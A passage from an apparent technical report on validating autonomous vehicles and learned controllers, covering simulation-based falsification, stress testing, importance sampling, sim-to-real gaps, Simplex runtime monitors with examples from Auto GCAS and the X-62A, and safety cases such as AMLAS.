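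As the parts become available, engineers substitute them for the models. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, define four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What runs | A fault it could reveal in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Models of the driving logic and the world | The detection range is too short |
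| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software in a simulated world | The software forgets where a pedestrian was a second ago |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the onboard computer, with simulated inputs | The computer reacts 0.3 seconds late, which adds almost 6 metres at 70 km/h |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical car in partly or wholly virtual surroundings | The brakes respond differently from their model |

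The Department of Defense recommends running the finished system's exact software in the simulator where practical. A buyer may have to negotiate access to that software in the contract. Running it faster than real time can make the results less realistic, because some decision software works properly only at normal speed.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement. Engineers choose which features of a scenario may vary and over what ranges. They also turn the requirement into a margin, a number that is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it does not. A program then runs a series of scenarios and records the margin for each. Any scenario with a negative margin is a counterexample.

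Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, pauses and walks on. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's, so the margin was the smallest distance between the two centres during the run minus 2.5 metres. The tests varied when the pedestrian started (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before pausing (4 to 7 metres) and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds).

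The team sampled these ranges at random and ran 1,294 scenarios. About 2 per cent broke the requirement. The failures followed no simple pattern, so a few tests chosen by hand could easily have missed them.

Random sampling becomes wasteful when failures are rarer or more features vary. The margin can then guide the search. If lengthening the pause from one second to two reduces the margin from 3 metres to 1, the program should try a longer pause. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses a similar idea. Its tool predicts where the car could go next to identify near misses, then tries small variations on each one. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it found more than twice as many failures as a random method and was about 2.5 times faster.

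### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier may return a failure that is extremely unlikely in practice. Suppose it finds that the braking system hits a pedestrian who sprints into the road at an angle that only one pedestrian in ten million would take. The system also fails when a pedestrian hesitates and the detector then misses several images in a row. A pedestrian hesitates once in 100 crossings, and the detector misses the images in one of every 250 such cases, so this failure occurs once in 25,000 crossings. It is 400 times as likely as the sprint, so engineers should probably fix it first.

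Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats the search as a game against the system being tested. At each step, a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. It loses points for unlikely disturbances, and many more if the run ends without a failure. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the program can score the path one step at a time by adding their logarithms. Over many runs, it learns to find failures that need only fairly ordinary disturbances.

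Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions in a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. A variant compares two systems and looks for scenarios in which only one fails. Engineers could use it after retraining a network to check whether the new version has lost an ability.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to software that predicts an aircraft's route. Adaptive stress testing found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and those failures were more likely to occur. They intended to report the failures to the developers before deployment, and hoped to find problems that tests based on the written requirements would miss.

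The most likely path to failure depends on the probabilities engineers assign to each disturbance. If they wrongly assume that the detector's misses are independent, the program will underestimate the probability of failures that require several misses in a row. These searches also tend to converge on one failure and leave others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Even if the probability of the most likely path is correct, the system's overall failure rate may be higher, because many other paths may also end in failure.

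### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary conditions and count failures. If the true failure probability is *p*, the relative error after *n* independent runs is about

√[(1 − *p*) / (*np*)]

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million, with a typical error of 10 per cent of that probability, takes about 100 million simulation runs, which would produce about 100 failures. If each run takes 30 seconds, they would need 95 years on one computer, or about five weeks on 1,000 computers.

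Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 hesitates in ordinary traffic, but engineers make half of them hesitate in the simulator. Hesitation is now 500 times too common, so each failure with a hesitating pedestrian should count as only 1/500 of a failure. In general, if a scenario *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in ordinary conditions and *q*(*x*) in the simulator, its weight is

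*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

To estimate the failure probability, engineers add up the weights of all the failures and divide by the total number of runs.

In the ideal case, every failure has the same weight. If failures occur in 1 per cent of the simulated runs and their true probability is one in a million, that weight is 0.0001. The formula for relative error then applies with 0.01 in place of *p*, so only about 10,000 runs are enough to reduce the relative error to 10 per cent. One computer could finish them in three and a half days at 30 seconds per run.

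Engineers can't normally reach this ideal because, as *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out, choosing the perfect sampling distribution requires knowing the failure probability they are trying to estimate. They have to guess which scenarios are dangerous, and a bad guess can make the estimate worse than if they hadn't guessed at all.

Suppose half of the one-in-a-million failures involve a car cutting in and the other half involve a stopped lorry in fog. The engineers think only of the first kind, so their sampler makes cutting-in failures occur in 1 per cent of runs but makes fog so rare that the lorry failure occurs once in ten million. Each cutting-in failure has a weight of 0.00005, and each lorry failure a weight of 5.

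In 999 out of 1,000 such studies, the 10,000 runs would include no lorry failure. The estimate would be about half the true value, yet its calculated error would be a reassuring 10 per cent. In the remaining study, one lorry failure would push the estimate to about 500 times the true value. The average across all the studies would be correct, but if the sampler never included fog, that average would be wrong too.

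Another method, called splitting, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. A program first estimates how often a car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian, then how often those cases lead to a distance below 4 metres, and so on. If there were six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of the failure would be one in a million. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports that an adaptive version gave better results than plain simulation or importance sampling on several traffic requirements.

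### Training traffic to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose the sampling distribution. In their simulation, most surrounding vehicles behaved like drivers in recorded traffic. At each moment, the network set the probability that the most dangerous vehicle nearby would make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

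Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly on a related task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives a network no information about crashes. The researchers therefore removed these moments, which made up more than 99 per cent of the training data for a two-lane motorway.

They then tested a simulated automated car on 400-metre stretches of that motorway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and about once in 310 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the crash rates estimated from the hostile traffic agreed with those from ordinary traffic. Plain simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the rate to within 30 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, while the new method needed about 91,000.

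If all tests had carried equal weight, about 9,400 would have been enough at the hostile traffic's crash rate. Because the weights were unequal, the method needed about ten times as many tests, but it was still roughly 2,000 times faster than plain simulation.

A different way of training the network caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting sampler underestimated the crash rate. A large number of simulated crashes therefore does not show that a sampler works.

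The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for the plain method. These results cover other vehicles and road shape, but not conditions such as weather. The agreement in the motorway study was between two simulations, so it shows that the weighting worked, but not that real cars would crash at the same rate.

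### Learned world simulators

Programmers traditionally build the roads, vehicles and sensors of a simulator by hand. In newer simulators, a neural network learns to generate what the sensors would record. Waymo (2026) introduced one that produces camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos.

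Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users or alter the car's route. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and ask whether it could have continued safely. They can't tell from the recording alone, because its images don't change when the car does something different. The model can also create scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant in the road.

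Waymo described the output as highly realistic but published no measurements of how closely it matches real driving. Such measurements would be hard to obtain for the rarest scenes, because few lidar recordings exist of events such as tornadoes. Generating a scene also does not show how often it occurs. The model is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating a crash rate, unless engineers get the frequencies from another source.

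### How closely simulations match reality

Researchers can compare a simulation with reality at three levels: the sensor data, the vehicle's movements, and the outcome of the test, such as whether the car hit someone. The outcome matters most for safety, but it can differ even when the sensor data match. Making the simulated images more realistic may not change how the car behaves, but a slight delay can turn a near miss into a collision.

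Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 measured sensor data or perception, 96 measured driving behaviour, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Just three covered all of these and the vehicle's physical response.

Fremont and colleagues compared simulated and real outcomes by repeating seven of their simulated scenarios on a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Setting up took eight people about half a day.

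| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe scenarios nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was useful for choosing track tests. Scenarios selected with it led to five unsafe runs, including a collision in which the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In several of the others, the car kept switching between giving way and trying to pass first.

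The distances matched much less well. In one scenario, the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 metres, while the real one came within 1.94 metres. Part of this difference arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand, so the team simulated four track runs using their actual timings. The paths still differed by about a metre on average, and by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

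Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the causes of such differences. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, and repeated the tests in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality. In mixed reality, the car moves physically and its real sensor data includes added virtual objects. They tested a network that steers directly from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with lidar and then plans a route. The numbers of failed runs were:

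| System and track | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Software-in-the-loop testing produced false alarms by failing a camera network that worked on the real track, and false confidence by passing systems that failed in reality. On an easier track, every run succeeded in every arrangement, so a comparison using only easy tests would have shown no difference in outcomes.

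To find out why the lidar system failed only in reality, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. Both the real and the simulated car then completed all eight runs. The simulated lidar data had been too clean to cause the errors that the real sensor made. The simulated car also moved differently, with a left turning circle about 45 per cent too tight, but in these tests the differences in perception affected behaviour more.

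Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test, but the samples are small and an indoor model car is much simpler than a car on a public road. Mixed reality also requires a physical vehicle. Developers can use a small, cheap one before the real vehicle exists, although the Department of Defense warns that tests on small platforms may not reveal interactions that occur in the complete system.

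### When a search exploits the simulator

An automatic search does not distinguish between a weakness in the car and a mistake in the simulator. Suppose the driving software fails in one scenario in 100,000, and a simulator error causes a false failure in one in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 scenarios would probably contain neither, but a search that found every failure would return ten false ones for each real one. Such a search meets the objective engineers specified, as a model does when it exploits a badly designed reward.

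Even a simulator's collision detector can be faulty. *ICSFuzz* (2024) reports collision-detector bugs, which the simulators' developers confirmed. If a detector misses a crash, the test may record a pass.

One safeguard against simulator errors is to repeat a failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This should remove many failures caused by an error in one simulator, but all three can share the same mistake, such as lidar data that is too clean. The rule may also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. A physical test is stronger evidence, and engineers may be able to run one for a few important failures.

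Repeating a test in the *same* simulator is also worthwhile, because results can vary with identical inputs. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises research by Osikowicz and colleagues, which found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may give inconsistent results. The behaviour of the system being tested can vary too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a robot controlled by a model that can produce different actions given the same instruction in the same setting. If a scenario causes a failure in only one run out of five, engineers need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

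### Finding failures and estimating their rate

The number of failures a search finds depends on which scenarios it tried and how long it ran, so neither 500 failures nor zero is enough to show how safe the system is. Even the 2 per cent in Fremont and colleagues' random sample is not a failure rate for real streets, because they gave every pause between one and three seconds the same probability, and real pedestrians may rarely pause for that long.

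Engineers who want to improve a design can accept these limits. They can learn from a single genuine failure that the software keeps switching between giving way and passing, and a false alarm mostly wastes their time. Rough probabilities are also enough for them, since a failure is worth understanding even if nobody knows how often it will happen.

A claim about the failure rate requires realistic scenario probabilities, sampling that covers every important kind of failure, and a simulator that rarely passes a system that would fail in reality. Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator. If a car's estimated failure rate is one in a million, but the simulator misses failures that would really occur in one scenario in 10,000, the true rate is about 100 times higher than the estimate, however precise the estimate appears.

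Checking the simulator to that standard would again require long physical tests. As with the delivery robot's trips, showing that false passes are rarer than one in a million would take about 3 million representative tests without a false pass. Testers could reduce this number by concentrating on scenarios where the simulator is likely to be wrong, but they would first have to identify those scenarios. For very rare failures, a simulated rate can add to confidence before road testing, but it cannot replace physical evidence.

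## Designing in a runtime monitor and a safe fallback

Proofs and simulations will miss some failures, so engineers also try to design systems that stay safe when a learned controller makes a mistake. In a runtime assurance architecture, a simpler, verified monitor checks the complex controller while the vehicle operates and can switch to a safe fallback. Engineers have to plan for the monitor while they are still choosing sensors, computers and brakes.

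### The parts of the Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts. In a driverless car that must not hit an obstacle, they could work as follows.

| Part | Job in the car | What engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | Steers, accelerates and brakes, perhaps with a neural network | It seldom proposes an unsafe command |
| Monitor | Measures the car's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle | The measurements are accurate and arrive in time |
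| Switching rule | Selects which controller's command reaches the wheels | It never accepts a command that would leave the fallback too little room |
| Fallback | Brakes as hard as possible | The car stops within the predicted distance |

With this design, engineers can concentrate verification on three simpler parts instead of having to prove that the neural network is safe in every situation, which is usually impossible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers do not have to repeat this verification when they change the complex controller. Retraining the delivery robot's detector after 2,900 trips would still reset the count of failure-free trips, but it would not affect a proof about a separate monitor and its brakes.

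Engineers must also plan for the monitor early, because it may need its own sensor and computer and must be able to override the main controller. If they train the controller by reinforcement learning, they also have to decide whether the monitor should be active during training. An active monitor would prevent accidents, but the controller might come to depend on its corrections. Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to combine reinforcement learning with a monitor as an open research question.

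### The switching condition

A monitor that waits until the system breaks a safety limit acts too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every limit now, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling toward it at 100 mph. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

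Let *x* be the current state, *u* the proposed command, *F*(*x*, *u*) the state one control step later, and *R* the set of recoverable states. The switching condition is:

accept *u* only if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*; otherwise use the fallback

If the car starts in a recoverable state, it stays recoverable at every step, whatever the complex controller outputs. The rule accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state, and the fallback keeps the car in *R* by definition.

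For a car at distance *d* from a stationary obstacle, moving at speed *v*, the condition is

*d* − *v*Δ*t* − ½*u*Δ*t*² ≥ (*v* + *u*Δ*t*)² / 2*b*

where *u* is now the proposed acceleration, Δ*t* the length of a control step and *b* the deceleration under full braking. The left side is the distance that will remain after one more step, and the right side is the distance the car will then need to stop.

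Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 7 m/s² and receives a new command every tenth of a second. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the rule accepts these commands only if the obstacle is at least this far away:

| Proposed command | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 31.2 m |
| Hold the speed | 30.6 m |
| Brake gently at 3 m/s² | 29.7 m |

At 31 metres from the obstacle, the rule allows the car to hold its speed but not accelerate. If it does, it is 29 metres away one step later, and the rule rejects all three commands. The fallback brakes fully and stops the car after 28.6 metres, just short of the obstacle. A rule that checked only the current state would have allowed one more step, since the stopping distance of 28.6 metres is less than 29. The car would then have started braking at 27 metres and hit the obstacle at about 17 km/h.

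The guarantee holds only if the car can brake as hard as assumed. If the road is slippery and the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h when the fallback takes over at 29 metres. Engineers could assume slippery roads everywhere, but the fallback would then take over at about 52 metres even on dry asphalt. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Checks that look one control period ahead need little computing, but they depend on an accurate description of the safe region and intervene too often when that description is too conservative.

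A single formula describes the recoverable states of a braking car. For more complicated vehicles, engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback at every step and check that it ends in a safe state. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its errors grow over longer time spans.

Simulating the fallback also lets designers use one that nobody has verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can be safe if the monitor checks each plan before the vehicle relies on it. When a new plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. Safety then depends on the monitor and its model of the vehicle.

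### How much a monitor reduces risk

Suppose a learned controller proposes an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of these commands. An unsafe command then gets through once in 100,000 hours:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The monitor's 1 per cent miss rate has to hold in the conditions in which the controller fails. Suppose the controller and monitor use the same camera, and low sun causes most of the controller's mistakes. If the monitor misses 30 per cent of unsafe commands in low sun, about three get through in 10,000 hours, 30 times as many as with a 1 per cent miss rate. Tests in ordinary daylight could still show a miss rate of 1 per cent.

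Shared hardware and software can also cause such joint failures. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor and fallback run on the same operating system as that controller, a system crash may stop them too. A second copy of a learned model adds little protection because it is likely to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors. For example, a laser scanner that stops the delivery robot for any solid object would not need to recognise a person under an umbrella.

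Measuring the miss rate is difficult because unsafe commands are rare. By the formula for a test without failures, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 unsafe commands, and the controller would take about 300,000 hours to produce that many. Testers can instead send unsafe commands to the monitor deliberately. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) includes a plan for a hypothetical flight test in which a scripted controller exercises the monitor in some tests and a neural network does so in others. However, if testers send all 300 commands on cloudy days, they will not discover the problem with low sun.

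A full estimate must include failures of the fallback and accidents that false alarms cause, such as a lorry hitting a car that brakes for nothing. If every unsafe command that gets through causes an accident, the accident rate is

*r*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*] + *ag*

Here *r* is the rate of unsafe commands, *m* the monitor's miss rate, *f* the chance that the fallback fails when needed, *a* the rate of false alarms, and *g* the chance that a false alarm causes an accident. Suppose the fallback fails once in 200 uses, and the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours, of which one in 1,000 causes an accident. The accidents per million hours are then:

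| Monitor | Missed commands | Fallback failures | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 1 per cent | 10 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Misses 30 per cent when the controller fails | 300 | 4 | 10 | 314 |
| More sensitive: half the misses of the first, four times the false alarms | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 |

In this example, the more sensitive monitor catches more unsafe commands but doubles the number of accidents, so engineers have to choose the monitor's threshold by looking at the whole system. Even with a monitor, the controller has to be good, because doubling *r* in the formula doubles the accidents from missed commands and fallback failures.

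Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the job, or when engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. In those cases, the monitor adds cost and parts that can fail.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence that the architecture works comes from fighter aircraft flown by people. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot fills the role of the complex controller. The fallback on the F-16 is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the manoeuvre if the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground.

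In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. This order made sense because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose all its protection.

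In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would be a nuisance. The designers concluded that a recovery was acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the figures at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, but individual saves such as the one in Arizona are hard to dispute.

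The results may not carry over fully to learned controllers. The pilot and the monitor mostly fail for different reasons. For example, a pilot fainting does not affect the accuracy of the monitor's terrain map. But if a neural network and its monitor share a camera, a camera fault can make both fail.

Auto GCAS also shows that engineers can sometimes add a monitor later. The Air Force began fitting it to existing F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The laboratory describes it as a software update, which suggests that most of the hardware it needed was already on board. Adding a monitor to a robot whose brakes respond only to its main computer would require new wiring or brakes.

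Even so, retrofitting takes time and money. The US Navy is only now about to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a similar system to its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. These programmes do not show how much less it would have cost to design the system in from the start.

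### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Its safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The school left this system unchanged when it installed machine-learning models in 2022.

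The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that learned controllers from two programmes flew the aircraft in 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes. They could also update a controller with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. An official attributed this fast turnaround largely to the safety system.

One of the programmes, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution, later flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Those 21 probably include some of the December flights, so adding the two counts would count some flights twice.

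These flights are good evidence that a separate safety system lets engineers change learned software quickly. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that every test had been rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The flights are weaker evidence that the controllers themselves were safe. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, but does not say how many times it was disconnected automatically.

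The X-62A's final fallback was also a trained test pilot, which an uncrewed aircraft would not have. Uber relied on a person in Tempe too, but its software did not alert the operator when it detected an emergency. The X-62A's safety system, by contrast, stabilises the aircraft before the pilot takes over.

Engineers have since tested a less abrupt monitor on the X-62A. A simple switch can make a vehicle jerk back and forth between two controllers near a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the commands instead:

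command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover. The fallback in these tests was a level turn away from the boundary.

In September 2024, the team ran 14 test scenarios in five flights, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the mathematical model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, which seems fair for a first trial, but the overshoots show that a guarantee about a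 model may not hold exactly for the aircraft.

Tests with learned controllers have continued. In April 2026, an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme tested additional safety rules to keep autonomous software within user-set limits.

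### Where the approach fails

A monitor can only protect against hazards it can detect. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a stored map, so it would not react to a new tower missing from the map. The delivery robot's laser scanner could detect a wall but might miss a patch of ice. The Department of Defense also warns that it is a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. Altitude and speed are easy to measure, but there is no simple formula for predicting whether a driver is about to pull out.

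The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. An aeroplane's fallback may be to circle, but this is safe only until the fuel runs low, so something other than the fallback must eventually land it.

Some tasks require the vehicle to approach what the monitor is meant to avoid. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing, when the aircraft has to descend to the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. It therefore does not protect pilots in either situation.

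Two monitors can also require incompatible actions. Pulling up to avoid a hill, for example, might take an aircraft into forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first and accepts that the aircraft may violate the other limit. A single system that considers both dangers can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

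The hardest case is a monitor that needs machine learning to recognise the danger. A distance sensor can detect something in the robot's path, but it cannot distinguish a child from an empty cardboard box. Engineers can make the robot stop for both and accept more false alarms. If they instead train a second network to tell them apart, they lose much of the advantage of a simple monitor, because they have to check the network's data, measure its errors and repeat the tests whenever they retrain it.

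Using the first network's own confidence as the monitor is even weaker. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) note in *GURU* that a learned model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and that its confidence has the same blind spots as its answers. Their company builds a system with independent checks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. If the robot's detector does not recognise a person under an umbrella, it may report an empty pavement with high confidence.

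The Department of Defense calls runtime assurance a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, but it also allows machine learning for detecting anomalies. One vehicle can reasonably use both if the learned detector can only make it more cautious. For example, the detector could slow the robot when a scene looks unusual, while the laser scanner could still stop it. A detector error could then delay the robot unnecessarily but could not cancel an emergency stop.

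## Building the safety argument alongside the design

Tests, proofs, simulations and runtime monitors each support only part of the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is the argument that connects them to that conclusion. Engineers can write it after the system is finished, but if they start when they have only a concept, the argument can influence which evidence they collect and what they build.

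### The parts of a safety case

In their safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is facts such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim that nobody justifies is an assumption. A case also needs a context, such as the operating domain, because a robot that is safe in a warehouse may not be safe on the street.

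"The robot is safe" is too vague for evidence to support directly, so engineers replace it with more precise claims. For the delivery robot, the main claim could be that it stops before it touches a person in its path. The context is the city's pavements, wet or dry, at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot uses its laser scanner for emergency stops. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows at 1 m/s² on wet paving, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of about 1.6 metres. The argument is that the robot will stop in time if three smaller claims are true:

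| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it | What engineers have at the concept stage |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects any person by the time they are 2 metres ahead | Tests with dummies that stand, sit and lie down, in rain and sun | A drawing of the robot |
| The robot starts to brake within 0.3 seconds of detecting someone | Times recorded on the robot's own computer | The supplier's estimate |
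| The robot then stops within 1.2 metres | Brake tests on wet paving | A calculation |

The argument also assumes that the person is standing still.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A symbol marks any claim that still needs support.

### Starting with the concept

At the concept stage, all three smaller claims still need support, but the engineers have time to plan for it. The second claim requires a record of when the robot detects a person and when it brakes, so they can include a recorder in the design. The third requires a test on a wet surface, so they know to book one.

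Checking the first claim exposes a fault in the design. Suppose the drawing puts the scanner 60 centimetres above the ground, with a horizontal beam. The beam would pass over a person lying on the pavement, so no valid test could support the claim. The engineers can lower the scanner to 15 centimetres, which at this stage only requires changing the drawing. If they wrote the case after building the robots, they might be tempted to exclude people lying down from the claim instead, which would make the argument valid without making the robot safer.

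According to Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, offshore oil operators in Australia already produce the safety case at the design stage and use its hazard analysis to modify the design. Zotov adds that major accidents used to recur in North Sea oil but have ceased since the industry there adopted safety cases. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes in the industry.

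### AMLAS, a method for learned components

The robot's camera detector needs a longer argument than its scanner because the detector's behaviour depends on data and training. The University of York developed a method for such components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published as guidance. AMLAS covers much of the same work as the European aviation process, but each of its six stages also produces part of a safety case from a reusable template. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the stages on a car's stop-sign detector.

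In Stage 1, engineers set the scope by working out which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the detector. In the example, the detector must correctly locate a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must keep reports of non-existent signs to less than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In stage 2, engineers translate these requirements into measures that suit machine learning. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed objects, false detections and position errors. The detector must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

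Engineers must then check that the translation is valid, and the threshold in this example looks too low. A detector that found the sign in 92 per cent of frames, always in the right place and without false detections, would score about 0.92 and pass, despite failing the original 95 per cent requirement. Paterson and colleagues say that justifying the threshold means showing it satisfies all three original requirements, so a careful reviewer should catch this.

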